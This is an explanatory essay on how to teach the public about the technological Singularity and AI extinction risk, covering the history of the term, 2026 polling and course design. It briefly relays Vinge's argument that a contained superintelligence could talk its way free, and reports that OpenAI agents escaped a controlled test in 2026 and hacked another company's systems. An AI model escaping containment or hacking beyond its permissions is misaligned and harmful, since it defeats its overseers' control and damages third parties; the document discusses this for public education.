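# Explaining the Singularity and existential risk from AI to the general public

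## What the Singularity and existential risk mean

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which machines more intelligent than people drive change so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The two ideas are usually discussed together because people might be unable to stop a machine more intelligent than they are. But they are separate ideas, and the word "Singularity" has at least three meanings, so anyone explaining either idea to a general audience needs to define the terms first.

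### From Good to Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating toward "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant technology in general. The argument about machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in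 the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good wanted the machine built, which is easy to forget given how the argument later developed. He opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building one early. His caution takes up only half a sentence, where he says the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

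Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the kind of machine Good had described, first in a 1983 magazine essay and then at length in a paper for a NASA symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He compared the size of the change to the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can run "what if" experiments in their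 heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such experiments faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. He also complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing implication that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term "Singularity" in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist website, quotes his definition of it as a future period when technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology and be better off, whereas Vinge had written that the human era would end. Strickland (2009), in *At the New Singularity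 University, Ray Kurzweil Will Train Young Futurists*, summarized Kurzweil's forecast as a future in which we live forever while intelligent machines deal with hunger and disease.

### Three senses of one word

By 2007 people were using the word "Singularity" for all of these ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), then a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, complained of "Singularity paste" and distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

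The core claim of Kurzweil's school of accelerating change is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so one can forecast fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's version of the Singularity is the event horizon, named after the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer sees nothing. The core idea is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that a future produced by smarter minds will differ in kind from anything we have experienced. In the strong version, the future after superhuman intelligence arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be that intelligent yourself to know what it would do.

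Yudkowsky and Good favoured the idea of an intelligence explosion, which starts from the premise that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can in turn improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

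The core claims support one another, and a sensible person could hold all of them. The strong claims conflict. Take this sentence:

> People who believe in the Singularity think they can forecast the technology of 2099.

People who believe in the Singularity disagree about whether the future can be forecast from current trends in technology. Some expect progress to follow smooth curves, and they make forecasts by extending those curves. Others believe in an event horizon past which forecasting fails, because by 2099 minds smarter than ours would be making the decisions, and nobody can predict what such minds would decide. Believers in an intelligence explosion think today's curve gives dates that are far too late, because progress will run at the speed of transistors once machines do the inventing. All three groups use the word "Singularity", so a listener who hears one speaker give a timetable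 for the century and another call the future unknowable will reasonably conclude that Singularity believers contradict themselves.

Dates add to the confusion. An entry on LessWrong, an internet forum, gives Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as 2045. Vinge gave dates too, while denying that anyone could see past the event. These positions are consistent, because one can estimate when something will happen without knowing what will follow, but a speaker has to point this out. The familiar calculation behind 2045 extends the growth in computing power until a thousand-dollar computer matches all human brains combined. Transpolitica, though sympathetic to the general idea, finds four faults with this forecast: transistors now shrink more slowly, software does not improve along a smooth curve, a single breakthrough (such as the one in neural networks around 2012) can upset any schedule, and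 the trend depends on a stable society.

Vinge's own paper contains all three senses, so the confusion can't be blamed on journalists alone. He took his date largely from the steady curve of computer hardware, he wrote that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale, and he called the result a point "where our models must be discarded". Anyone who learned the word from him learned it with the senses already mixed. Others later used the word more loosely. Singularity University, a school that Kurzweil helped to found, uses "singularity" for little more than the disruption that comes when a new technology overtakes an old one. This has happened dozens of times, as when digital photography overtook film.

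### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can, about as well as they can. A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an older name for the same idea. Popular accounts present these as levels. For instance, Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* goes from narrow AI, which it describes as today's single-task systems, through general AI to superintelligence. The levels are useful, but that description of narrow AI no longer fits the products most people know, since a single chatbot now drafts letters, writes programs and works through mathematics.

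Even careful writers skip the step from general AI to superintelligence. Transpolitica's chapter opens by equating the Singularity with the creation of AGI, but a few lines later describes the trigger as AIs that are "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". These could be the same event or happen decades apart, or the second might never happen. Good's argument is about how the first would lead to the second, so a listener who has heard them treated as one will not see what the argument is for.

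Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Good's phrase "docile enough" is an early statement of the need for it. Containment, by contrast, means keeping a system where it can do no damage whatever its goals are. Vinge doubted that containment would work. He argued that if you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, over the years you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. He was hardly more hopeful about building rules of conduct into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

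Existential risk includes both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say in what becomes of them. Audiences tend to notice only extinction. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility and asked his readers to consider the various ways humans treat animals. A disaster that kills millions is a catastrophe, but it is not existential if humanity recovers. Calling something a risk also doesn't mean expecting it to happen. A person can put the chance of extinction at a few per cent and still call it the most important problem there is.

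Neither the Singularity nor existential risk implies the other. A Singularity might go well. Kurzweil expects it to, and the science-fiction writer David Brin, whom Transpolitica cites, distinguishes a "positive singularity", in which ordinary people share in the advances by choice, from a negative one. Vinge treated extinction as one possible outcome, not as part of the definition. If nobody can foresee what follows a Singularity, as the strong form of the event-horizon view holds, then nobody can rule out disaster, but that is different from predicting it.

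Humanity could also end without a Singularity. In his 1983 essay, Vinge listed nuclear war, biological pestilence and Malthusian doom (a population outgrowing its food) among the possible reasons the universe seems so empty of other intelligence. AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. A system well short of superintelligence might do irreparable harm if people gave it control of the wrong weapons. So accepting or doubting the Singularity does not by itself settle how seriously an audience should take existential risk.

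### How the preferred word changed

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed its name. According to MIRI (2013), it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University the month before and had agreed to change its name so that nobody would confuse the two organisations. It also reported market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working under a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", and advised a very general one. People often say the word "Singularity" had become an embarrassment, and that did play some part, at least among supporters. One commenter on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the change, thought the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "weird initial associations". That is one person's comment,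 but it fits what the researchers had told the institute.

Writers on the danger increasingly chose the word "superintelligence" over "Singularity", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in the title of his 2014 book. The most likely reason is that "superintelligence" only names a kind of machine. A writer can ask whether such a machine is possible, or safe, without taking a view on exponential curves, a date in 2045 or the merging of people with computers. This made the subject easier to explain to the public for about a decade.

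The United States government then gave "super intelligence" a different meaning by adopting it as a name for AI. On 22 September 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported that President Trump meant to drop the term "AI" from official documents. On 29 September he issued the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), from the same day, describes it as an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Under the full text, published in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes.

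For now, the new term "Super Intelligence" means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in federal law. The definition in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans, which plausibly includes a spam filter. The motive for the change was public relations. The Hindustan Times ties it to a backlash over jobs and electricity prices, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. Trump's own explanation was that "the other word is a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

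The order has had little legal effect so far. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, it changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. It gave the president's science adviser sixty days to draft a new statutory definition, but only Congress could enact it. Trump has put more pressure on ordinary speech. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that after the midterm elections he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details.

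In the week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which used "superintelligence" in nearly the researchers' sense. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the proposed ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Because a system could meet the second test without being especially intelligent overall, this definition makes "superintelligence" partly a name for existential risk and no longer keeps the two ideas separate.

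An American who hears that superintelligence might end the human race may now think the speaker means the chatbot on his phone. Or he may remember that the president inaugurated the era of Super Intelligence in September and that little changed the next day. Speakers can no longer leave the word undefined. The phrase "machines far better than the best people at nearly all mental work" is longer, but no executive order has given it another meaning.

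### Why the subject is hard to explain

Even when the terms are clearly defined, the claim concerns an event that has never happened. A doctor who warns about smoking can point to smokers, but when Vinge asked himself what the month after the Singularity would be like, he admitted that he had "only analogies to point to". The best he could find was the rise of humankind, which happened once and which nobody recorded. Listeners therefore cannot check the claim against experience or similar cases, and have to judge a chain of reasoning. They would ordinarily rely on expert opinion here, but the experts disagree about whether superintelligence is near, possible or dangerous.

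Most listeners will have first met the idea of the Singularity in fiction. This is hardly their fault, since the idea partly developed there. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers were the first to feel its force, when they found they could no longer write plausibly about the far future. One result of meeting the idea in fiction is the reaction that Yudkowsky called "Apocalyptism", the "dreaded fourth meaning" of the Singularity. Somebody reads a blog post about a newspaper article, learns the conclusion but none of the reasons for it, and comes away believing only that some crazy nerds expect some huge nerd thing to happen. Yudkowsky imagines such a person calling it "geek religion".

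Fiction also gives people a mistaken picture of the mechanism. In the usual story, the machine "becomes self-aware" and turns on its makers. Transpolitica rejects self-awareness as a definition of the Singularity because the threats and opportunities come from what a system can do, whether or not it has conscious thoughts or feelings. An audience with this story in mind will spend the question period on whether computers can be conscious. That is a fine question, but a machine with no inner life could still design its successor or pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it.

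## Finding out what the audience believes and choosing an aim

Most American audiences in late 2026 have already heard that AI might kill everyone, and many people in them say they are worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A speaker who presents the risk to these people as news will waste time. But people who say they are worried hold different beliefs, and an explanation that suits one belief can fail to address the others.

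### What "could", "concerned" and "high risk" measure

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Two weeks later, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate consequences of the growth of AI. Only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Reuters and Ipsos poll, also from October, 62% of voters agreed that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk.

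Fear need not have changed in the fortnight between the first two headlines, even though it appears to have halved, because the same belief can lead to different answers to different questions. Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 5%. She thinks AI could get out of control, so she belongs to the 62%. She is also very concerned, because she thinks 5% is far too much when everybody's life is at stake, so she belongs to the 73%. Then the ABC pollster asks her to rate extinction alongside hacking, which 73% of that sample called a high risk, and job losses, which 65% did. A 5% chance doesn't seem high to her next to those, so she is not in the 33%.

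A question that uses "could" measures only whether people think something is possible. "Concerned" combines how likely people think it is, how bad they think it would be and how strongly they feel about it. "High risk" comes closest to probability, but "high" is undefined. A graded scale is more informative. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. The top two answers add up to 37%, close to the ABC figure, and all three to 63%, close to the Reuters figure, so the polls agree more closely than their headlines do.

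The answers to these questions probably partly reflect a general dislike of AI. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI in general, the same share that Quinnipiac later found, in September, to be very concerned about human survival. Naming a cause also raises reported concern. In April 2023, 43% of the 1,000 Americans YouGov surveyed were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, whatever the cause. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction, but a named cause is easier to picture.

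### What people name unprompted

All these pollsters presented the idea to people and asked for a reaction. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks and tries to raise public awareness of the danger, instead asks Americans, without mentioning AI, to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts a person as aware if AI appears anywhere on the list ("robots" and "computers" count, "technology" does not). The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026.

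Each round had about 300 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so chance alone could move a figure by about five points either way. The Observatory admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. But the figure has risen every time with the same method, and the rise since December is larger than chance would usually produce.

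Over the same years, the answers to the prompted Reuters/Ipsos questions barely moved. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization. In August 2025, 58% feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind", as Government Technology reported, and the October 2026 figure was 62%. The wording changed a little each time, and the last sample included only voters. These changes could have hidden a real shift in opinion, but it seems more likely that the people willing to accept the possibility already did so by 2023, and that number has stayed steady while more people have come to think of the risk without being prompted.

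In British surveys, the share of people who name AI as an existential risk depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) put an open question to 1,452 adults and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov offered the British a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Most other causes did better in the open question (climate change got only 38% from the list), probably because people filled all three blanks but ticked only about two boxes. Elsey and Moss suggest that AI did worse in the open question because people may not think of it but find it plausible once it is mentioned, or may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly. AI also scored low in an open question to specialists. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers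 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers said that out-of-control AI worried them most.

People may also believe in the danger without giving it priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of the sample listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction but didn't list AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected it. A speaker would need to know whether these voters don't quite mean it or see nothing that a vote could do about it.

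### How audiences differ

Concern about AI ending humanity now differs more by political affiliation than it did in 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports 61% and 44% in 2026. The ABC poll shows a similar gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still describes AI as not polarized, which may be true of general attitudes, but a teacher with a politically mixed class can expect some students to associate the warning with the other political side.

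The age pattern in one country is a poor guide to who worries about AI in another. YouGov's 2023 survey found that 60% of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or more. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Russia, based on an online survey of 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November. Asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated, 18% called them definitely justified, 41% rather justified and 31% exaggerated. The share who thought them justified was 49% among people aged 18 to 29 and 68% among those over 60. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since one asked about extinction and the other about loss of control, but they show that young people aren't the more worried group everywhere.

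A teacher also can't guess what people believe about AI from how much they use it. In 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were afraid of extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative. The questions differ, and people who used these tools in April 2023 were an unusual group. Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reports that adults who know more about current AI capabilities recognise the risks more readily and favour stronger regulation. None of these findings show whether teaching people about AI makes them more afraid, because people who already worry may read more about it.

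Many people's opinions are also unstable. Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their answers on AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 (1 would mean that people's positions relative to one another hadn't changed). Quite a few people changed their minds between the surveys without taking a course.

### Doubts and misunderstandings

People who reject the danger rarely cite science fiction as their reason. When researchers asked Americans why they disagreed with a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a little over a third said that other problems mattered more. That share may be inflated because the statement itself compared AI with other dangers. Nearly a quarter did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and more than a fifth said it was not a threat yet. About one in eleven thought AI would stay under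 human control. Only 5% said that AI was incapable of harm, typically because it has no feelings or awareness, and 3% mentioned science fiction.

A teacher should sort these objections before answering them. "Climate change matters more" is a judgement about priorities that a well-informed person can hold. "A computer only does what someone programmed it to do" is a mistake a teacher can correct, since present AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data. "Not yet" is harder to sort because it may well be true of today's systems, but it gives no reason to wait unless people will notice the danger in time and be able to fix it quickly. Students usually leave that premise out, and asking them for it does more good than contradicting them.

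Films about machines that become conscious can reassure people as well as frighten them, because a listener who is sure that no computer will ever be conscious may feel safe. A teacher who tells a frightened student only that machines aren't conscious will give him the same false comfort.

The most common confusion is between misuse and loss of control. Quinnipiac found 52% of Americans more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found most people worried about both, and more worried about misuse. That ranking is reasonable, but a listener who hears an argument about loss of control as an argument about bad people will think the remedy is to keep AI away from them, which does nothing about a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. A recent case helps to show the difference. In the summer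 of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company knowing. Nobody had ordered them to do this, whereas a criminal who tells a chatbot to break into a company is misusing it.

"Control" has looser meanings too. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is a fear of dependence. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% of 4,446 adults expected unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control, which could mean anything from unemployment to extinction. Some people's answers seem contradictory. Android Central (2025) reports that most Americans in a poll thought AI would destroy humanity, and also that 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. A less intelligent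 system could conceivably destroy humanity, but probably few respondents had reasoned this way.

### Questions to ask first

A teacher can learn most of what she needs by having the audience spend ten minutes answering written questions anonymously. The first question has to come before anyone mentions AI, perhaps on a sign-up form for a whole programme of talks, because people who have enrolled in a course on the Singularity will know what the teacher wants to hear.

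1. Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years?
2. How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? How sure are you of that number?
3. How would it happen, in three or four sentences? If you think it won't, what would prevent it?
4. What would a machine need before it could do this: consciousness, a body, hatred of people, a person giving it orders, or something else?
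5. Which public problem would you spend less on in order to spend more on this one?

The third question is the most useful. Two students may both answer 30% to the second question, but one then writes "it realises we're a threat and launches the missiles" and the other writes "terrorists get it to design a virus". They need different lessons, because the first is thinking of a film and needs an explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The second already understands misuse but has not yet come across the argument about control.

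### Four aims

How to use the answers depends on the aim, and people who explain AI risk often pursue several aims without telling the audience or realizing it themselves. The aim of understanding is met when a listener can state the argument and the main objections in terms their supporters would accept. Calibrated judgement means her confidence fits the evidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if about a fifth of the things she calls 20% likely happen. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, so the practical test is whether the listener can give reasons for her estimate and will revise it if one of them turns out to be wrong. Concern means she takes the danger seriously and cares about it. Political action means she votes, writes to a legislator or joins a campaign.

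Understanding, concern and calibrated judgement don't always go together. A sceptic may understand the whole argument and feel no concern, and many of Quinnipiac's 73% are presumably concerned without being able to state any argument. Calibration and concern can even conflict, as with the 17% who think it "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who warned of extinction in September, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, which is alarming but still leaves a good chance of survival. A teacher who wants calibrated judgement has to ask the 17% for their reasons, and some of them may become less frightened as a result, which a campaign would count as a loss.

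The Observatory is open about its political aim. When 24% of its participants named AI in December 2025, Otto, who wrote up the result, judged that "we're not there yet", because a majority for regulation aimed at extinction risk was still unlikely. Support for regulation is a sensible measure of success for a campaign but would be a bad one for a class, since a student who mastered the subject but decided against regulation would count as a failure.

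### Whether to teach or to warn

Those who want teaching without steering argue that because experts disagree, a teacher shouldn't settle the question for students who can't check her reasoning and whose grades she controls. Steering also backfires with a suspicious audience, because people who notice it will discount the whole lesson, including the parts that are true. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The Future of Life Institute found that one in five adults trusts nobody for guidance on AI safety.

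Every lesson influences students in some direction, but that does not justify steering them toward a particular conclusion. A teacher who spends an hour on extinction instead of jobs is already signaling what matters, and one who gives every view equal time may leave an impression she thinks is false. But choosing a topic only commits the class to thinking about it, and students can do that and still reach a conclusion the teacher dislikes.

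The argument for warning the public is based on consent. A few companies are risking everyone's lives, and people can't object to a risk they don't understand. The duty to warn applies even when the danger is uncertain. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 5% chance of falling this year should tell the drivers, even if her colleagues disagree, and she shouldn't qualify the warning so heavily that they miss it.

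Critics of that argument can answer that Americans have already been warned, since most followed the news and nearly three-quarters say they are concerned. On this view, people lack the reasoning, and more alarm will not supply it. The engineer should also tell the drivers her estimate and that her colleagues dispute it. But Jain's voters, who expect extinction and rank other issues above it, suggest that many people have not absorbed the warning.

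The right to be warned therefore entitles people to hear that the danger may be real, how likely informed people think it is, and why. It does not entitle the speaker to choose their politics, though campaigners sometimes want it to justify more than informing people. In a course with grades or compulsory attendance, the aims should be understanding and calibrated judgement. If students ask, the teacher can give her own estimate once they have seen the arguments against it. A speaker at a public meeting, whose audience can leave, may aim at concern or action if she says so at the start. She still has to explain the argument, because listeners who share her alarm without understanding the reasons for it won't be able to answer sceptics.

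## Designing a course for students from any field

A course gives students time to read the argument, question someone who rejects it and change their minds more than once. Universities have offered courses on the Singularity since at least 2010, and teachers have taken the subject to engineers, doctors, retired people and executives who pay thousands of dollars for a week. Few of these teachers have published results. None of the courses discussed here had a control group, so nobody knows whether one design teaches better than another. But the teachers did record their choices, some enrolment and attendance figures and, often most usefully, what students complained about.

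### The Alberta course

The fullest record of such a course comes from the University of Alberta in Canada. *Bridging the Gap between the Technological Singularity and Medicine* (Solez, Bernier and colleagues, 2013) describes the course "Technology and the Future of Medicine", which Kim Solez, of the medical faculty, and his colleagues planned in the spring of 2011. That May they presented the plan to focus groups of undergraduates and graduate students, who wanted students and teachers from business, law, engineering, art and other fields as well as medicine. The groups also wanted the course open to every faculty and to the public. Undergraduates could join if an interview showed they were mature enough for the discussions.

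The course first ran in the autumn of 2011 as continuing education for medical professionals, and became a regular graduate course in the winter of 2012. Each term had 26 sessions of 80 minutes. The first lectures covered the Singularity, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and medical ethics, to give students the basic concepts before specialised lectures on subjects such as medical privacy, 3D printing, and what the Singularity might mean for a poor country like Nepal. Each student chose a faculty mentor and wrote and presented a paper, which made up most of the grade.

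Many of the lecturers were guests, some of whom spoke from other countries over Skype. The best session described in the paper was with David Pearce, a British philosopher. Students watched him on video for about ten minutes, then questioned him directly for the remaining seventy. Solez and colleagues say this session demonstrates the validity of the course's design. It shows at least that students from mixed backgrounds could sustain a conversation with a philosopher for over an hour.

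In the winter of 2012, two students took the course for a grade, alongside twelve professionals. Five students registered the next term and fourteen the term after. Solez and colleagues attribute the growth partly to the first two students, who recommended the course to others. They also collected anonymous ratings of every lecturer and changed lectures mid-term in response, but they published neither the ratings nor any test of what students had learned. The evidence they did publish concerns people who watched the lectures on YouTube.

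### The viewing data

YouTube shows a video's owner how many people watch each moment of it, so a passage that viewers replay or jump to appears as a peak. The Alberta team checked all its videos in May and June 2013 and found five prominent peaks.

The highest came an hour and eight minutes into a lecture on quantum biology, when the speaker predicted that "all the textbooks will be rewritten by quantum physicists". Another came when a computer scientist compared a mouse's mental life with a human's, and intelligence with superintelligence. Two more came while students were speaking, one about a laboratory technique for studying proteins and the other about a company whose main product was the "Subtransmuter 1000". The last came when the subject was a flying car that was supposed to be ready for production in 2015.

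Solez and colleagues interpret these peaks as the moments that audiences connected with. But each video had a clickable table of contents, so a peak may only mean that a link had an attractive title. The software also did not distinguish between ten people watching once and one person watching ten times. This matters most for the two peaks in which students were speaking, since people like to watch themselves and send the link to their friends. Solez and colleagues also conclude that lecturers' personal stories were among the most memorable parts of the course, though none of the five peaks they describe occurs during such a story.

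Even if the peaks measure interest, they don't measure learning or whether what people heard was true. Two of the five peaks fell on bold predictions that did not come true. The textbooks have not been rewritten, and Solez and colleagues themselves write that the quantum effects known so far play only a minor role in biology. The flying car was not ready in 2015. A teacher who used this data to improve her lectures would learn to make more such predictions. The mouse is a better model, because the comparison held people's attention and was about the subject of the course.

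The audience figures also need care. The paper gives a ratio of about one viewer in class to a hundred online, based on dividing the most popular video's views, some 1,700, by a class of seventeen. The median view count in the paper is 135, or about eight views per student.

Solez and colleagues say that the course balances advocacy of technology with scepticism. The second lecture on their list is titled "The Technological Singularity Explained and Promoted". Others, such as "FutureHype" and several on "promise and perils", sound more critical, though titles aren't enough to judge a course by. But a student who hears the teacher promote the idea in the same week she first learns about it will find it harder to say later that she doesn't believe it. Solez and colleagues end the paper by hoping that such courses will make a good outcome for humanity more likely, which is a campaigner's aim,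 even though the course is graded.

The paper also defines its central term in several ways. In the abstract, the Singularity is the point at which machines become smarter than humans and so trigger a merging of the two. In the introduction, it is the sum of innumerable advances that could rupture human history with unpredictable results. The first definition includes Kurzweil's forecast, so it excludes a future in which superintelligent machines kill everyone.

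### Who can take the course

The University of Alberta has since dropped the interview. Its course *Technology & the Future of Medicine* is open to students from all faculties, has no prerequisites and lets people sit in before they register, according to the course website. At Yale, the promise of "no math and no programming" was a critical factor for many of the students who enrolled in a spring 2024 course on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Future Presidents*, by Candon, Georgiou and colleagues. Only about a tenth of the undergraduates were in science or engineering. Of the 75 students who began the course, 67 finished, a dropout rate similar to that of other Yale courses without prerequisites.

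Virginia Tech's *Technological Singularity* is for final-year students with advanced technical backgrounds. One of its objectives, quantifying the barriers to whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain in a computer), would be out of reach for students from nontechnical fields. But the university justifies the graduate version, *Advanced Technological Singularity*, by saying that many of its engineering students do research in machine learning, yet few can explain what true machine intelligence would look like or mean for society. If that is so, technical training does not teach students to explain these ideas, and a teacher who requires it shuts out most students without saving much explanation.

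A course open to everyone can disappoint people who expected something else. In 2023 the University of Texas at Austin put together a fourteen-week online course on AI in six weeks and invited students, staff and outsiders. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 788 people signed up, of whom only 132 were undergraduates taking it for credit. Some of the others had wanted to learn how to use AI tools, or how to teach with them, and were disappointed. When the university expanded the course in 2024, it admitted only students. A clearer description might have helped as much as restricting admission. A course on the Singularity needs one even more, because in 2026 some people will sign up expecting to learn how to use chatbots.

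Singularity University selects students by application and by price. In 2009 it charged $25,000 for nine weeks, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. The encyclopedia article *Singularity University* reports that Google's money later made the summer programme free and that more than 3,000 people a year applied for 80 places, but the school withdrew the programme in 2018 after the grant ended. The school kept its executive programme. KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singularity University* describes a $12,000 class attended by hackers, senior Defense Department officials and company executives. The programme now costs $14,900 for five days, and Singularity University's *The Singularity Exponential Executive Program* gives its purpose as inspiring the mindset needed to start or reshape companies. That is a legitimate purpose, but a school that charges people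 nearly $3,000 a day to "think like a futurist" has little reason to dwell on the case against futurism. University teachers can borrow its workshops but should look elsewhere for a reading list.

### What to teach first

Most teachers begin with how AI works and leave the Singularity and extinction until late. At Texas, "AI Alignment and Existential Threats" was the 13th of 14 lectures. A Yale course reached general AI in the 19th of 24. In *Honors 360* (Taciuch, 2025) at George Mason University, students read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* in ten of the 14 teaching weeks and came to AI safety in the last. *Intelligence* (Penn and Richard, 2026), a first-year seminar at Toronto, also leaves the Singularity until its final week.

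This order makes sense because students who think that programmers write out everything a chatbot does will misunderstand any argument about losing control of it. Candon and colleagues judged that students needed some direct teaching on what AI can and can't do before they could discuss it usefully. But the students who most want to hear about extinction may have left by the time the teacher gets to it. Live attendance at the Texas course fell from 387 in the first week to 170 in later ones, though some of the missing students were presumably watching the recordings. And if extinction comes up only once, in the last fortnight, students have no time to think of an objection and come back with it.

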